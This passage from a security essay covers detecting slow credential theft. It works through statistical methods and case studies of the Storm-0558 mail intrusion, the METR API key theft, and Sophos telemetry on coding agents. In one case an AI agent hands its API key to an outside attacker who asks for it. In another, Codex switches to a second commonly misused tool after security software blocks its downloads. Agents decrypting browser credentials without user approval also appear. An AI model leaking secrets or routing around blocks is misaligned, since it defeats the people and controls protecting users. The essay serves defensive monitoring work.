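A thief who knows *γ* can respond by taking less. Ramtin and colleagues studied this adversary and found that the damage peaks when *γ* × KL₀ stays near a constant, so that the delay is of the same order as the time between false positives. In the example, this peak is at about two reads every three days. That thief lasts 236 days and makes about 150 reads, compared with 122 for the thief who takes two a day. Going even slower gains nothing on average, because a chance alert eventually prompts an investigation. This assumes a CUSUM tuned to the thief's actual rate and an analyst who investigates every alert thoroughly, and the second assumption is more doubtful.

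The defender doesn't know the thief's rate in advance. Ward and colleagues faced an equivalent problem in detecting gamma-ray bursts with small satellites, and solved it with an algorithm that runs CUSUM for every possible *μ* at once. They also showed that for any fixed window of days, some CUSUM catches everything the window catches.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a simpler alternative. Each day the defender computes a new average from 98% of the old one and 2% of that day's count, so older days count for less. The standard deviation is 6.3 reads for the daily count but only 0.64 for the average. Two extra reads a day eventually raise the average by about three of its standard deviations, and half of that rise happens within 34 days. Kaplan, a marketer at the identity company Aembit, recommends the method for low-and-slow activity in *Anomaly Detection for Non-Human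 Identities*, citing research at Carnegie Mellon University.

### How much history the baseline needs

Every figure so far assumes the defender knows that the normal rate is exactly 40 reads a day. In practice, the defender has to estimate that rate from past logs. An estimate based on thirty days of history, or about 1,200 reads, has a standard deviation of 1.15 reads a day, which is more than half of the two reads a day the thief adds.

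Gamma-ray astronomers compare a count from the direction of a possible source with a count from empty sky. Fleysher, Fleysher and colleagues, in *Tests of Statistical Significance and Background Estimation*, describe a test statistic for this by Li and Ma. Let *N*₁ be the reads in *T* days of watching and *N*₂ the reads in *n* days of baseline, with *α* = *T*/*n*. Then

*U* = (*N*₁ − *αN*₂)/√(*α*(*N*₁ + *N*₂)).

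The top of the fraction is the surplus over what the baseline predicts, and the bottom is its standard deviation if there is no theft. The expected surplus is *δT*. Replacing *N*₁ and *N*₂ at the bottom with their normal averages, *λT* and *λn*, turns the fraction into

*U* ≈ *δ*/√(*λ*(1/*T* + 1/*n*)).

An even chance of an alert requires *U* to reach *z*, which means that

1/*T* + 1/*n* ≤ *δ*²/(*z*²*λ*).

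The right-hand side is 1/95 in the example. The two periods enter in the same way, so a shortage of history is as damaging as a shortage of watching. If 1/*n* alone is larger than 1/95, no *T* is long enough:

| Days of baseline | Days of watching for even odds |
|---|---|
| 30 | Never |
| 60 | Never |
| 100 | About 2,100 |
| 120 | 467 |
| 191 | 191 |
| 365 | 129 |
| 730 | 110 |

With a 30-day baseline, *U* averages at most 1.73 however long the defender watches, and the chance of an alert from this test never exceeds 9%. An even chance of an alert requires a baseline longer than about 95 days. Kaplan reports that Amazon's CloudWatch learns its bands of normal values from up to two weeks of data. Under the assumptions here, a two-week baseline can give an even chance of detecting a theft only if it exceeds five reads a day.

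Errors in the 30-day estimate also affect CUSUM. If the estimate is one standard deviation too low, the defender subtracts too little each day, and false positives arrive about every 130 days instead of the planned 1,000. If it is one standard deviation too high, the thief goes undetected for about 200 days instead of 61. The defender can't tell whether the estimate is too low or too high. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) reports that fitted control charts in factories vary in the same way, with some raising too many alerts and others too few, and that an average across charts can hide this variation.

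More history helps only if the normal rate stays the same, which is probably the approach's most serious weakness. Vianello treats the case in which the background rate differs by an unknown amount between the two measurements. That error doesn't shrink with time. For two extra reads a day to stand out by 3.09 standard deviations, drift in the normal rate must have a standard deviation of no more than 0.65 reads a day, or 1.6% of that rate. Few companies' agents are likely to be that steady over half a year. The calculation therefore gives a best case, and in a growing company the daily total may never reveal the theft.

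### One counter for each profile

The defender can avoid much of this noise by counting reads of each profile separately. In *T* = *z*²*λ*/*δ*², *λ* is then 0.1 for a single profile instead of 40, so detection is much faster if the thief keeps reading the same profile.

Suppose an alert fires on the fourth read of any one profile in a day. A profile normally has a 0.0000038 probability of reaching four reads in a day, so 400 profiles produce about one false positive every 650 days. The profile that the thief reads averages 2.1 reads a day and reaches four on 16% of days, so the alert fires after about six days, whereas monitoring only the total number of reads would take months to detect the same theft.

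The six-day figure assumes that the thief's number of reads varies from day to day. A thief who takes exactly two reads every day reaches four in a day only when two legitimate reads fall on the same day, which takes 214 days on average. A weekly alert at seven reads of one profile would catch this thief within a week of the first theft, and would give a false positive about once in five years if counted by calendar week.

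Each profile also needs its own baseline, because read rates differ. A profile that agents normally read once a day would break the four-read limit every 53 days without any theft. But 30 days of data include only three reads for an average profile, and none for about 20 of the 400. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 observations for counts with an excess of zeros, or nearly three years of daily counts. Pooling similar profiles is more practical, since 20 of them supply 1,000 daily counts in 50 days, provided they really are similar.

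Separate counters lose their advantage when the thief spreads out. A thief who rotates through 20 profiles doubles the normal rate of each, and the formula gives 95 days for one such profile, the same as for the total. Twenty is the square root of 400, and beyond it the total is the better count. (The true break-even is somewhat lower, since 400 counters need a stricter limit than one.)

In the extreme case, the thief reads each profile once, which takes 200 days at two a day. Each profile then has 21 reads in that time instead of the usual 20. The four-read limit fires only if the theft coincides with three legitimate reads of the same profile on the same day, and the chance of that happening at least once in the 200 days is 6%. CUSUM on the total would still need about 61 days to detect the theft, by which time the thief would have 122 of the 400 credentials.

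The defender has to rely on novelty signals or honeytokens to catch this thief. If the hijacked agent normally uses all 400 profiles, almost every pairing of agent and profile will have occurred within 90 days, so a novelty signal based on that pair won't raise an alert. If the agent normally uses only 30 profiles, the other 370 are new to it, and the first theft outside the 30 raises an alert. A new process or network address would also raise one. A honeytoken works without any access history, but only if the thief touches it.

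### When the theft is part of the baseline

If the baseline is a running average of the last 30 days, a new theft shows a surplus of two reads on its first day. The surplus then shrinks daily and is gone after 30 days, when the baseline has risen to 42. The visible surplus over the whole theft adds up to about 30 reads, so CUSUM with a threshold of 82 would detect the theft only by chance.

If the theft was already under way when learning began, no surplus ever appears. If the thief was active for half of the baseline, the defender sees a surplus of only one read a day, and detection takes 382 days instead of 95. Fleysher and colleagues met the same problem in astronomy. In a simulated search for gamma rays from the Galactic plane, including the source's own signal in the background estimate reduced the measured excess by 25%. For a source that never moves relative to the detector, the estimated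 background equals the signal, and *U* is always zero. To correct for this, they excluded the suspected region from the background estimate.

A defender can do something similar with time, for example by freezing a reference period and comparing every later month with it. The thief can't change a frozen baseline, but if the agents' legitimate workload rises by 5%, the surplus looks exactly like this theft. A compromise is to use a moving baseline that stays well behind the present, for instance by comparing the latest 129 days with the 365 days before them. The theft then stays out of the baseline until there is a 50% chance of catching it.

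Robust averages are of limited help against slow theft. Ward and colleagues prefer them for estimating a background because a single burst can distort an ordinary mean. A median is barely affected by one unusual day, but it still rises by about two reads when every day contains two extra.

An agent with no history can be compared with its peers. If *m* other agents do the same job, their reads during the same *T* days are the baseline, so *n* becomes *mT* and the condition reduces to *T* = 95 × (1 + 1/*m*) days. With nine peers, that is 106 days. A busy season raises all ten agents' reads together, so its effect cancels out. According to Kaplan, Microsoft's Sentinel compares identities with groups of similar ones in this way. The method fails if the agents' jobs differ by more than a percent or two, or if the same poisoned web page or extension has hijacked all ten.

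### Bursty traffic

Agents usually read credentials in bursts. A deployment job might fetch five in a second and then nothing for hours. Suppose the 40 daily reads come from eight jobs of five reads each, with the jobs arriving at random. The average is still 40, but the variance is 200, five times the Poisson value.

If *φ* is the ratio of variance to mean, *T* becomes *φz*²*λ*/*δ*², and the minimum length of the baseline grows by the same factor. With *φ* = 5, both rise from 95 days to 477. A daily limit would have to allow 90 reads, up from 61. CUSUM would take about 170 days, up from 61, if its steps and threshold were adjusted to the larger variance. If the defender keeps the Poisson settings, false positives become far more frequent instead.

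Busy periods add to this because they make neighbouring days resemble each other. If work rises by 10% for the two weeks before a product release, it produces 56 extra reads, as many as the thief takes in a month. Separating weekdays from weekends removes one regular pattern of this kind, but it doesn't remove the effect of releases, which don't follow a regular schedule.

Bursts also cause more false positives on the separate counters. If one read in 1,000 fails and the agent retries it three times within the day, the four-read limit produces a false positive every 25 days instead of every 650. Counting a read and its retries as one event prevents these extra false positives, but only if the log records the failures.

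If the distribution of read counts is unknown, the defender can replace each count with its rank among earlier counts. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) converts these ranks into scores that behave like normally distributed data. The score for a single new count can exceed three standard deviations only when there are at least 370 earlier counts, but a CUSUM of the scores can cross its limit after only seven. Seven counts are the minimum for an alert to be possible, and detecting a theft this slow would still take months of data.

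Burstiness can even help the defender if reads are grouped into jobs. In the example with eight jobs a day, the defender could count jobs instead of reads. If the thief's two reads a day each appear as a separate job, then *λ* is 8, *δ* is still 2, and *T* falls to 19 days. But if the hijacked agent adds the extra reads to jobs it was already running, the number of jobs stays at eight and the defender can detect the theft only by counting reads, which takes 477 days.

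## The State Department mail theft of 2023, caught by an unfamiliar application

Counting reads can take months to expose a slow thief, but if the thief does something new, an alert for unfamiliar behavior can work on the first read. In June 2023, such an alert led the US State Department to hackers who were reading its mail through an application that did not normally access it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the theft to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which has espionage aims and apparent ties to the Chinese state. No AI agent took part. The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about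 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The intruders got in with forged tokens, so they resemble an outsider who uses an agent's stolen key from another machine. State could find evidence of them only in the log of Microsoft's Exchange Online, the service that the tokens opened.

### From first access to alert

The Board's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Earliest access to any victim's mail that Microsoft identified |
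| 6 June | First known access at the Commerce Department |
| 13 June | First access to State mailboxes, as State told the FBI |
| 15 June | State's security team notices anomalies in access to its mail |
| 16 June | The team sees several alerts from its own rule and contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State establishes that the hackers have read six accounts |
| 21–24 June | The hackers read six more State accounts |
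| 23 June | Microsoft informs Commerce |
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the key behind the forged tokens |

If the date State gave the FBI is right, the alerts came three days after the first access. Commerce learned of its own intrusion after 17 days, and only because State had raised the alarm.

The Board heard that the campaign may have begun before 15 May, the start date in the table, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. Thirty days before State's report was 17 May, so the first known access is about as old as the oldest logs.

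The exfiltration was fairly fast. If the hackers took all 60,000 emails between 13 and 24 June, they averaged 5,000 a day from 13 accounts (State found the last account later). A volume signal might have caught them too. The case is still relevant to slower theft because the rule that caught them doesn't depend on volume.

The alert did not end the theft either. Eight days passed before Microsoft invalidated the key, and in the last four of those days the hackers accessed six more State accounts. State could not fix the flaw itself because it was in Microsoft's systems.

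### A list of applications

Exchange Online records a MailItemsAccessed event when a licensed user opens items in a mailbox using any program or protocol. The event's AppID and ClientAppID fields identify the application. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, explains that the State Department became suspicious because some events contained the AppID of an application that did not normally access mailbox items there.

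State's analysts had used these events to list every application that read mail in their systems. They then wrote an alert, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, for anything anomalous. Reduced to its core, the logic is:

```
known = applications that normally read mail here
on each MailItemsAccessed event:
    if AppID or ClientAppID is not in known:  alert
```

This is a novelty signal based on the application alone. State also had a rule that compared each application's interactions with Exchange Online against a baseline. The rule's alerts gave analysts details of the application and the mailboxes involved. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the team drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

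The advisory does not name the unfamiliar application. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) reports that the hackers came in through Outlook Web Access, the browser version of the mail program, but fetched the mail with their own PowerShell and Python scripts. Requests from these scripts may have carried a different application ID from those of an employee's browser, though Microsoft does not say that this was why the application was unfamiliar.

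Other fields would have been weaker evidence. Some requests carried the client names of ordinary Chrome and Edge browsers. The hackers also used proxies, machines that relay traffic to hide its origin, and sometimes worked from machines near their targets. Microsoft lists 30 of the proxy addresses. The hackers' hours were more revealing, since Microsoft found that they mostly worked Monday to Friday from midnight to 9 a.m. UTC, which is 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. in Washington in summer. A time-of-day rule might have flagged this for staff in Washington, but those were office hours for the ambassador in Beijing.

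Big Yellow Taxi had produced false positives before, and the Board says the activity behind these alerts could have passed for normal. State ranked the event as moderate and investigated anyway. The affected mailboxes belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which helped analysts make sense of the alerts. If an analyst had dismissed the first alert and added the application to the known list, the rule would have stopped flagging the hackers' access.

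### Why the tokens passed

A mail token names a user. Microsoft's identity system signs the token with a private key, and the mail service checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who holds the private key can create a token with a valid signature in any user's name.

Storm-0558 held a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. That year it also stopped replacing consumer keys after a large outage linked to the manual procedure. It had no alert for keys that were too old.

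The hackers opened government mail with a key meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft published its consumer and enterprise keys through a common service, and the software that checked tokens did not properly distinguish between them, so Exchange Online accepted an enterprise token signed with a consumer key. A separate design flaw let the hackers use one token to obtain new ones. How they got the key is still unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft said the most probable source was a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails, but in March 2024 it conceded that it had found no dump containing the key.

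So the tokens passed every check that Exchange Online made, and State had no reason to doubt any one of them. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log or event that would have revealed the theft. The anomaly was the combination of a valid user with an unfamiliar application.

Microsoft could have seen more than State. Its investigators first assumed that the hackers were stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on State's devices. They later noticed that the mail service's authentication data matched no token in the identity system's logs, and by 26 June they had worked out that the tokens were forged. (The Board dates the key's invalidation to two days before this discovery and does not explain the order.) A service that checks each token against a register of issued tokens would reject such a forgery at the first request. The Board reports that Google relies on such a register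 as far as possible.

A register is less useful against the thefts that agents make possible, because a hijacked agent, or an outsider with an agent's key, normally uses a genuine credential that would be in the register. The pattern of use may then be the only evidence, even for the company that issued the credential.

### Who had the log

State had MailItemsAccessed records because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included the Purview Audit (Premium) service that logged the event. Few if any other victims had bought that licence. State also had to analyse the log, which is very large. The Board heard that few organisations did this in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to.

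Microsoft turned on the logging for victims once it had identified them, but this captured only later events, so Commerce could not examine what had already happened. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, and only logs it supplied later dated the first access to 6 June. The British victims also lacked the enhanced logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not properly verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

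It is not entirely clear what Microsoft could see. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) reports that the company identified victims by looking for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application IDs, the same evidence State had used. Yet the Board found that Microsoft had not collected the earlier premium logs for Commerce. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from extra logging available only to its internal teams, which may explain part of the difference. The stolen key also helped, because once Microsoft had invalidated it, any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the hackers.

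Even customers with the right licence had a limited log history. After Microsoft's September 2023 post about the key, Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm of independent analysts, noted that customers now had reason to search their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. Its analyst Wes Miller calculated that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could no longer see anything before June 2023, while those on E5 could go back to September 2022. To search the whole period, a customer would have needed the right settings before April 2021, or copies of the logs stored elsewhere.

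### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft revoked the key, replaced its other signing keys, fixed the flaw in the token check and improved the monitoring of its identity systems. In July 2023 it announced that the cheaper Standard tier of Purview Audit would include detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, the company would keep Standard logs for 180 days by default, up from 90.

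Microsoft finished rolling out MailItemsAccessed, the event that mattered, to Standard customers in June 2024, a year after the theft. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) had quoted a security architect, Nathan McNulty, who expected it to reach them only in September 2024.

In January 2025 CISA warned that several business licences included auditing but did not yet have it on by default. Microsoft (2024) also told administrators who had customised a mailbox's audit settings that they had to add the new event themselves or reset the mailbox to the defaults. An organisation could easily believe that it had the log, then discover during an investigation that one important mailbox was missing.

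For a list of known applications, 180 days of history is probably enough. It is too short for the volume test in the vault example, which compared 129 days of reads with a 365-day baseline. The 180-day default is also too short for US federal agencies, which have to keep Microsoft's audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. CISA's playbook gives no alert thresholds, because these depend on the organisation. A customer who now receives the event for free still has to write its own alert rules, as State did before June 2023.

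### Would the rule catch an agent?

State's rule is attractive because a thief cannot evade it by slowing down. Unknown applications normally read no mail, so the first read stands out whether the thief takes one email a month or 5,000 a day.

The rule also produces few false positives where the list of applications is stable. If an organisation approves one new mail application a month and each triggers a false positive on first use, that makes 12 a year, even if staff open millions of emails. The Board does not report how many false positives State had, but a similar number would leave time to investigate an alert that looked only moderately serious.

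Agents can make the list much less stable. If each of a company's 500 employees adds one new agent a quarter, the same rule produces 2,000 false positives a year, or about eight every working day. Other novelty signals can flood analysts in the same way. A company can reduce the false positives by requiring staff to register agents before use, so that the agents are already on the list, but registration doesn't show what an agent does afterwards.

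A more serious limit is that State's rule would not fire on an agent that is hijacked or exceeds its task, because the agent still reads mail through its usual application, whose ID is on the list. The rule may also miss an outsider who signs in with the secret of an agent's own application, because the tokens they receive carry that application's ID. Detectors that learn other sign-in properties of software identities, such as the network they usually sign in from, can catch some of these cases.

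The rule would still catch some thefts by agents. If a coding agent finds an employee's mail password and signs in with its own script, the mail log will probably show an application that has never read that organisation's mail. But attackers have had time to adapt since the July 2023 advisory identified the fields that exposed Storm-0558, and a thief who can choose between several stolen credentials will prefer one that belongs to a familiar application.

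Microsoft describes a human example, a group it calls Storm-2755 that hijacked the sessions of employees at Canadian organisations to reach payroll and personnel processes. The thieves worked inside sessions the employees had already authenticated, so their activity blended into normal business and was less likely to be detected.

A defender can make the rule more specific by alerting on each new pair of application and mailbox. An assistant that has only handled one manager's mail would then trigger an alert when it opened the ambassador's. This produces more false positives, since one new application used by 1,000 people creates 1,000 new pairs, unless the defender groups them into one alert. Like the vault agent that uses all 400 profiles, an agent that already searches every mailbox would never trigger the rule.

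## The METR key theft of 2026, unnoticed for three weeks

In March 2026 an outsider stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used it for three weeks before METR's staff realised that the extra usage was not theirs. METR had no stable baseline of normal usage to compare it with. The State Department had noticed its intruders within days because few applications normally read its mail.

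METR (2026) estimates that the stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, an average of $28,600 a day or $1,200 an hour over three weeks. The theft was fairly fast, so it is a poor example of slow exfiltration, but it shows how much a noisy baseline can hide. A slower thief could go unnoticed in the same usage for far longer. No money changed hands, because the models' developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore describes the sum as the credits' commercial value.

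### How the attacker got the key

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (built largely by prompting an AI model) and had a fail-open flaw, which meant it would let everyone in if the login check broke. The check broke without any warning, and the dashboard stayed open for several days.

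METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard through certificate transparency lists, public records of the security certificates issued to websites. Someone who watches these lists can pick out new sites whose names suggest language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the dashboard for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to be able to return.

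The stolen key gave access to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data. METR's investigation, which the security firm Calif checked, found no compromise beyond that one key.

### Why nobody noticed

METR explains that its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens, the units in which providers measure text. In statistical terms, the baseline had a high variance. METR doesn't publish its normal daily usage, but Denning's test with *d* = 4 would probably have raised an alert on the first day unless the standard deviation of that usage was above about $7,100 a day. A running total, by the formula from the vault example, would have had an even chance of catching the thief within the three weeks unless the standard deviation was above about $42,000 a day. METR doesn't mention running any such test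 at the time, so its usage may have been much steadier than these figures.

A few extra rate-limit errors would also not have seemed odd to METR's staff. Providers cap how much a customer can use per minute and reject requests above that limit, so if a thief and an evaluation share a limit, more of the evaluation's requests will be rejected. That could alert the people running the evaluation, but METR's staff already saw many strange rate-limit errors, especially when testing unreleased models, and many of these had nothing to do with high usage.

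METR's usage dashboard also did not show rate-limited requests to all users, so some staff could not have seen a surge in rejections even if they had looked for one. Rejections can make up nearly all of a thief's traffic. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes a stolen key that someone used for over a billion requests in about a month. Google rejected 99% of them, and the rest cost $6,909. A chart of successful requests or of spending would have left out the rejected requests, which are supposed to be free.

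Finally, usage had no fixed cap. METR was not paying for the tokens, so no invoice or budget limited the thief, and METR could not set a spending limit on keys of this kind. A fixed cap works even when usage is irregular, provided that somebody can name an amount that legitimate work will never reach.

Spending can be capped even when free credits cover it. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly limit on what one project can spend on one service, such as the Gemini models. Google Cloud calculates that spending before it subtracts credits, so the limit should also stop a thief who is using free credits. METR does not name the provider whose credits it lost.

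### Signals that could have revealed the theft

METR has not published the stolen key's logs, so we can only infer which signals would have worked. The most obvious candidate is counting usage separately for each key. If only the researcher's dashboard used this key, its normal usage was probably a small part of METR's total, and $28,600 a day would have stood out. Anthropic already lets customers break usage down by key, model and time, to the minute, and shows them their rate-limited requests. OpenAI also lets customers group usage by key. But METR says only that the key belonged to its general account. If evaluations used the same key, separating usage by key would not have helped.

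An unfamiliar source address often reveals a stolen key, but this thief could log in to the researcher's server, and any requests sent from there would have come from the usual address. The provider logs these addresses, so METR could have checked them only if the provider shared them.

The choice of model could have helped reveal the theft if the thief preferred models that METR was not testing that month, but METR says only that the thief used publicly available ones. The time of day is weak evidence by itself, since evaluations can run all night. Usage in the quiet hours between evaluations is more useful. A thief who uses $1,200 of model access an hour around the clock raises usage in the day's quietest hour by as much as in its busiest, and usage in the quietest hour varies much less. A defender could track each day's lowest hourly usage as well as its total. This would work only if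 METR's legitimate usage sometimes fell close to zero and the thief did not stop at those times.

### Matching usage to planned work

METR began its response after staff recognised that the large increase in usage was not part of an evaluation. They had compared usage with planned work, which a program could do every day if the organisation kept a register of its runs. The figures in this example are invented, except that a thief starts on Wednesday at METR's average of $28,600 a day:

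| Day | Total usage | Usage by registered runs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Tuesday | $95,000 | $92,000 | $3,000 |
| Wednesday | $70,600 | $40,000 | $30,600 |
| Thursday | $37,600 | $8,000 | $29,600 |

Total usage falls on Wednesday, but the unexplained part rises tenfold. Subtracting the registered runs removes most of the variance, leaving the thief's usage and any small jobs staff did not register. If the total has a standard deviation of $40,000 a day, a running sum of it needs about 19 days for an even chance of catching this thief, but the theft is nearly six standard deviations above normal on its first day if the unexplained part has a standard deviation of $5,000.

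A much slower thief would still escape. At $100 a day, the same unexplained part would have to stay steady for about 65 years before the chance of detection reached 50%. To catch that thief, the organisation would have to require every request to belong to a registered run, which would leave almost nothing unexplained.

METR now has much of what such a check needs. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes a program that holds the provider keys and forwards requests from Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations. Middleman can break usage down by person, team, evaluation job and task. METR also requires whoever starts an ordinary evaluation to declare its models in advance, so a program could flag a run that calls an undeclared model. None of this is evidence about March, since the Middleman documentation does not mention the theft and the log that links usage to jobs did not include token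 counts until 18 September 2026.

A thief with a provider key can skip the proxy altogether, but then the provider's count will be higher than the proxy's. A defender can use that difference:

```
once a day, for each provider account that staff use only through the proxy:
    outside = tokens the provider counted - tokens the proxy logged
    if outside > 1% of the tokens the proxy logged:  alert
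```

This rule works without a model of how evaluations behave, because a busy day raises both counts equally. It would have flagged the METR theft within a day if all legitimate use of the account had gone through a proxy, but in March some didn't, because the researcher's dashboard had its own key. Hawk's users can still bypass Middleman with their own keys, and a defender would have to count that usage separately.

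Lost log entries would cause false positives. Middleman drops an entry if writing it would slow down a request, but it counts the entries it loses, so an analyst can check whether the losses explain the gap. The rule would miss a thief who stole a researcher's login to the proxy, because both counts would include the stolen usage. The proxy's log would still show the stolen usage under that researcher's name, probably without a job attached.

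### What METR changed

METR revoked the researcher's access, shut down the server and replaced every credential on it. It then took two further steps, either of which might have prevented the theft. It tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on personal machines and introduced a security review for any app a researcher wants to make public.

To improve detection, METR also added spend alerts to keys where it could, began monitoring for unusual key use, and expanded its logs of API usage and database queries. It worked to remove "noise" alerts as well. METR gives no thresholds and does not say how many false positives remain, so readers cannot judge how well the new monitoring works.

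A spend alert's value depends on how the organisation divides its keys. If the dashboard had had its own key, an alert at $5,000 a month would have fired after about four hours of theft. On a key shared with evaluations, the same alert would fire in any month with a large evaluation, and staff would soon ignore it, as they had ignored rate-limit errors. METR's decision to cut noisy alerts while adding new ones therefore seems sensible.

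METR also made its credentials expire sooner. A key that expired after a day would have limited the loss to about $28,600 if the thief had been unable to get another. This thief could return to the server by SSH and might have collected each new key. Shorter-lived keys would still have helped the defender, because each return would have created another access event.

METR's next two warnings came from outside the organization. In May, someone tipped it off that hackers were probing its systems, apparently seeking money and possibly access to advanced models. An independent researcher then reported that METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data. METR believes the hackers never found this flaw.

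### The $82,000 Gemini bill

A month before the METR theft, someone stole a key from a three-person software company in Mexico and used it for Google's Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the company normally spent $180 a month on Gemini and that the thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) dates the compromise to 11–12 February and reports a roughly 455-fold increase. That figure compares two days with a month; per day, spending rose from $6 to about $41,000, nearly 7,000-fold.

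The METR thief used $28,600 a day, so the two thefts were of similar size, but the baselines differed. The usual Gemini bill was so small and steady that nobody could mistake the new charges for ordinary work, and one of the developers wrote that the jump "is not 'normal variability.'"

Even so, the developers discovered the theft only after the surge. At a constant rate, the thief's charges would have exceeded the company's normal monthly bill in about six minutes. A steady baseline makes an alert rule easy to write, but someone must still set one up. Tom's Hardware notes that Google offered request limits to some Gemini customers and budget alerts to others. Google's representative told the company that customers are responsible for protecting their keys, and by early March Google had not reduced the bill.

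An automatic detector did catch a similar theft in April. *~$4,368 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a historically-leaked client-side key* (2026), a post by Pablo Ariel Fahnle on Google's forum, describes a key that his company had used only for Safe Browsing, a service that checks web addresses for known threats. The key's usage had been low and flat for more than three years. Google's cost anomaly detection emailed him after measuring $4,368 in charges for a day forecast at about $12. All the charges were for generating images, video and speech, which the project had never done, so a novelty signal that flags any model new to a key would have fired at the first request. The key worked for Gemini because of a flaw described in Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, which let keys meant for services such as Maps silently gain access to Gemini.

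Cost data can arrive too late to stop a fast thief. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), another customer reports that the charges took 10 hours to appear. At the Mexican thief's rate, that delay would cost about $17,000. IT Brief UK describes a newer Google feature that compares early cost signals with a project's history before the billing data is final. This feature should work far better for an account with steady spending than for one like METR's, where a large evaluation can look just like a theft.

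Google also offers a monthly spend cap for each Gemini project. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the cap takes about ten minutes to act, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. The Mexican company would have paid about $290 for those ten minutes. But The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes a customer who watched $5,000 in charges appear in five minutes and paid $10,138 in total, although he said he had spending caps in place. At that speed, a ten-minute delay alone would let through about $10,000.

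A cap also does not stop a thief who stays below it. If the Mexican company had set its cap at $500 a month, somebody could have taken $10 a day indefinitely, and only a comparison with earlier bills would have revealed it.

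## Coding agents whose normal work looks like theft

METR's staff missed a theft because their legitimate usage was so irregular. Coding agents create a similar problem because even a single legitimate action can look like theft. An agent testing a website or repairing a build may decrypt saved passwords or print a file full of secrets. A detector that treats these actions as theft will interrupt legitimate work, but if it learns to accept them, it may also miss a real leak. Both errors have happened, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell detectors.

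### A week of blocked actions

Sophos sells security software that monitors how programs behave on customers' computers and blocks behaviour typical of attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers Windows machines running this software over seven days in June 2026. It counts actions "downstream" of an AI agent, and its examples use process trees, which show which program started which. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, PowerShell's actions are downstream of Claude Code.

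Of the hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% were for credential access and 28.8% for execution, meaning attempts to run suspicious code. Sophos counted machines, so repeated triggers of one rule on the same machine counted as one hit. Four rules produced all the credential-access hits. The most active, Creds_3b, accounted for 42.6% of them and Creds_6a for another 36.2%, while the other two rules shared the remaining fifth or so.

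The Creds_3b rule fires when a process decrypts browser credentials through DPAPI, the Windows service that protects them. DPAPI normally decrypts a user's data for any program running under that user's account, so both agents and thieves can easily use it. In one example, Claude Code used a browsing skill from GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. The skill started a chain of programs that ended with PowerShell decrypting browser data. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly benign but thinks the rule should still have fired.

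Another agent closed the browser's processes, then ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It also ran a command that lists the entries in Windows Credential Manager. It was running with a setting that skips permission requests, so its user probably hadn't approved each step. Sophos says the Credential Manager command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call.

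Persistence no longer distinguishes an attacker either. OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website, using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When the software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to a second such tool.

The 56.2% is a share of blocked activity, so it doesn't show how often agents trigger these rules. Sophos doesn't report how many machines were involved. The sample may be small, since the percentages fit a total as low as 73 (with 41 making up the 56.2%), but they also fit any multiple of those numbers. The share also depends on which rules Sophos has set to block. For rules that only record an action, evasion (38.5%) and communication with outside servers (34.0%) were the largest categories, and credential access made up less than 10%.

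A modest number of harmless alerts can make a good rule much less useful. Suppose a rule fires ten times a month and nine of those alerts are attacks. If agents add 40 harmless alerts, the rule still finds all nine attacks, but only 18% of its alerts are attacks. Sophos says the shift is not large yet and calls its data "a first-pass, short signal dump". Because Sophos sells the detector, it has an interest in concluding that its rules work as designed, but it published the command lines, so other analysts can judge the examples.

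### A leak that became routine

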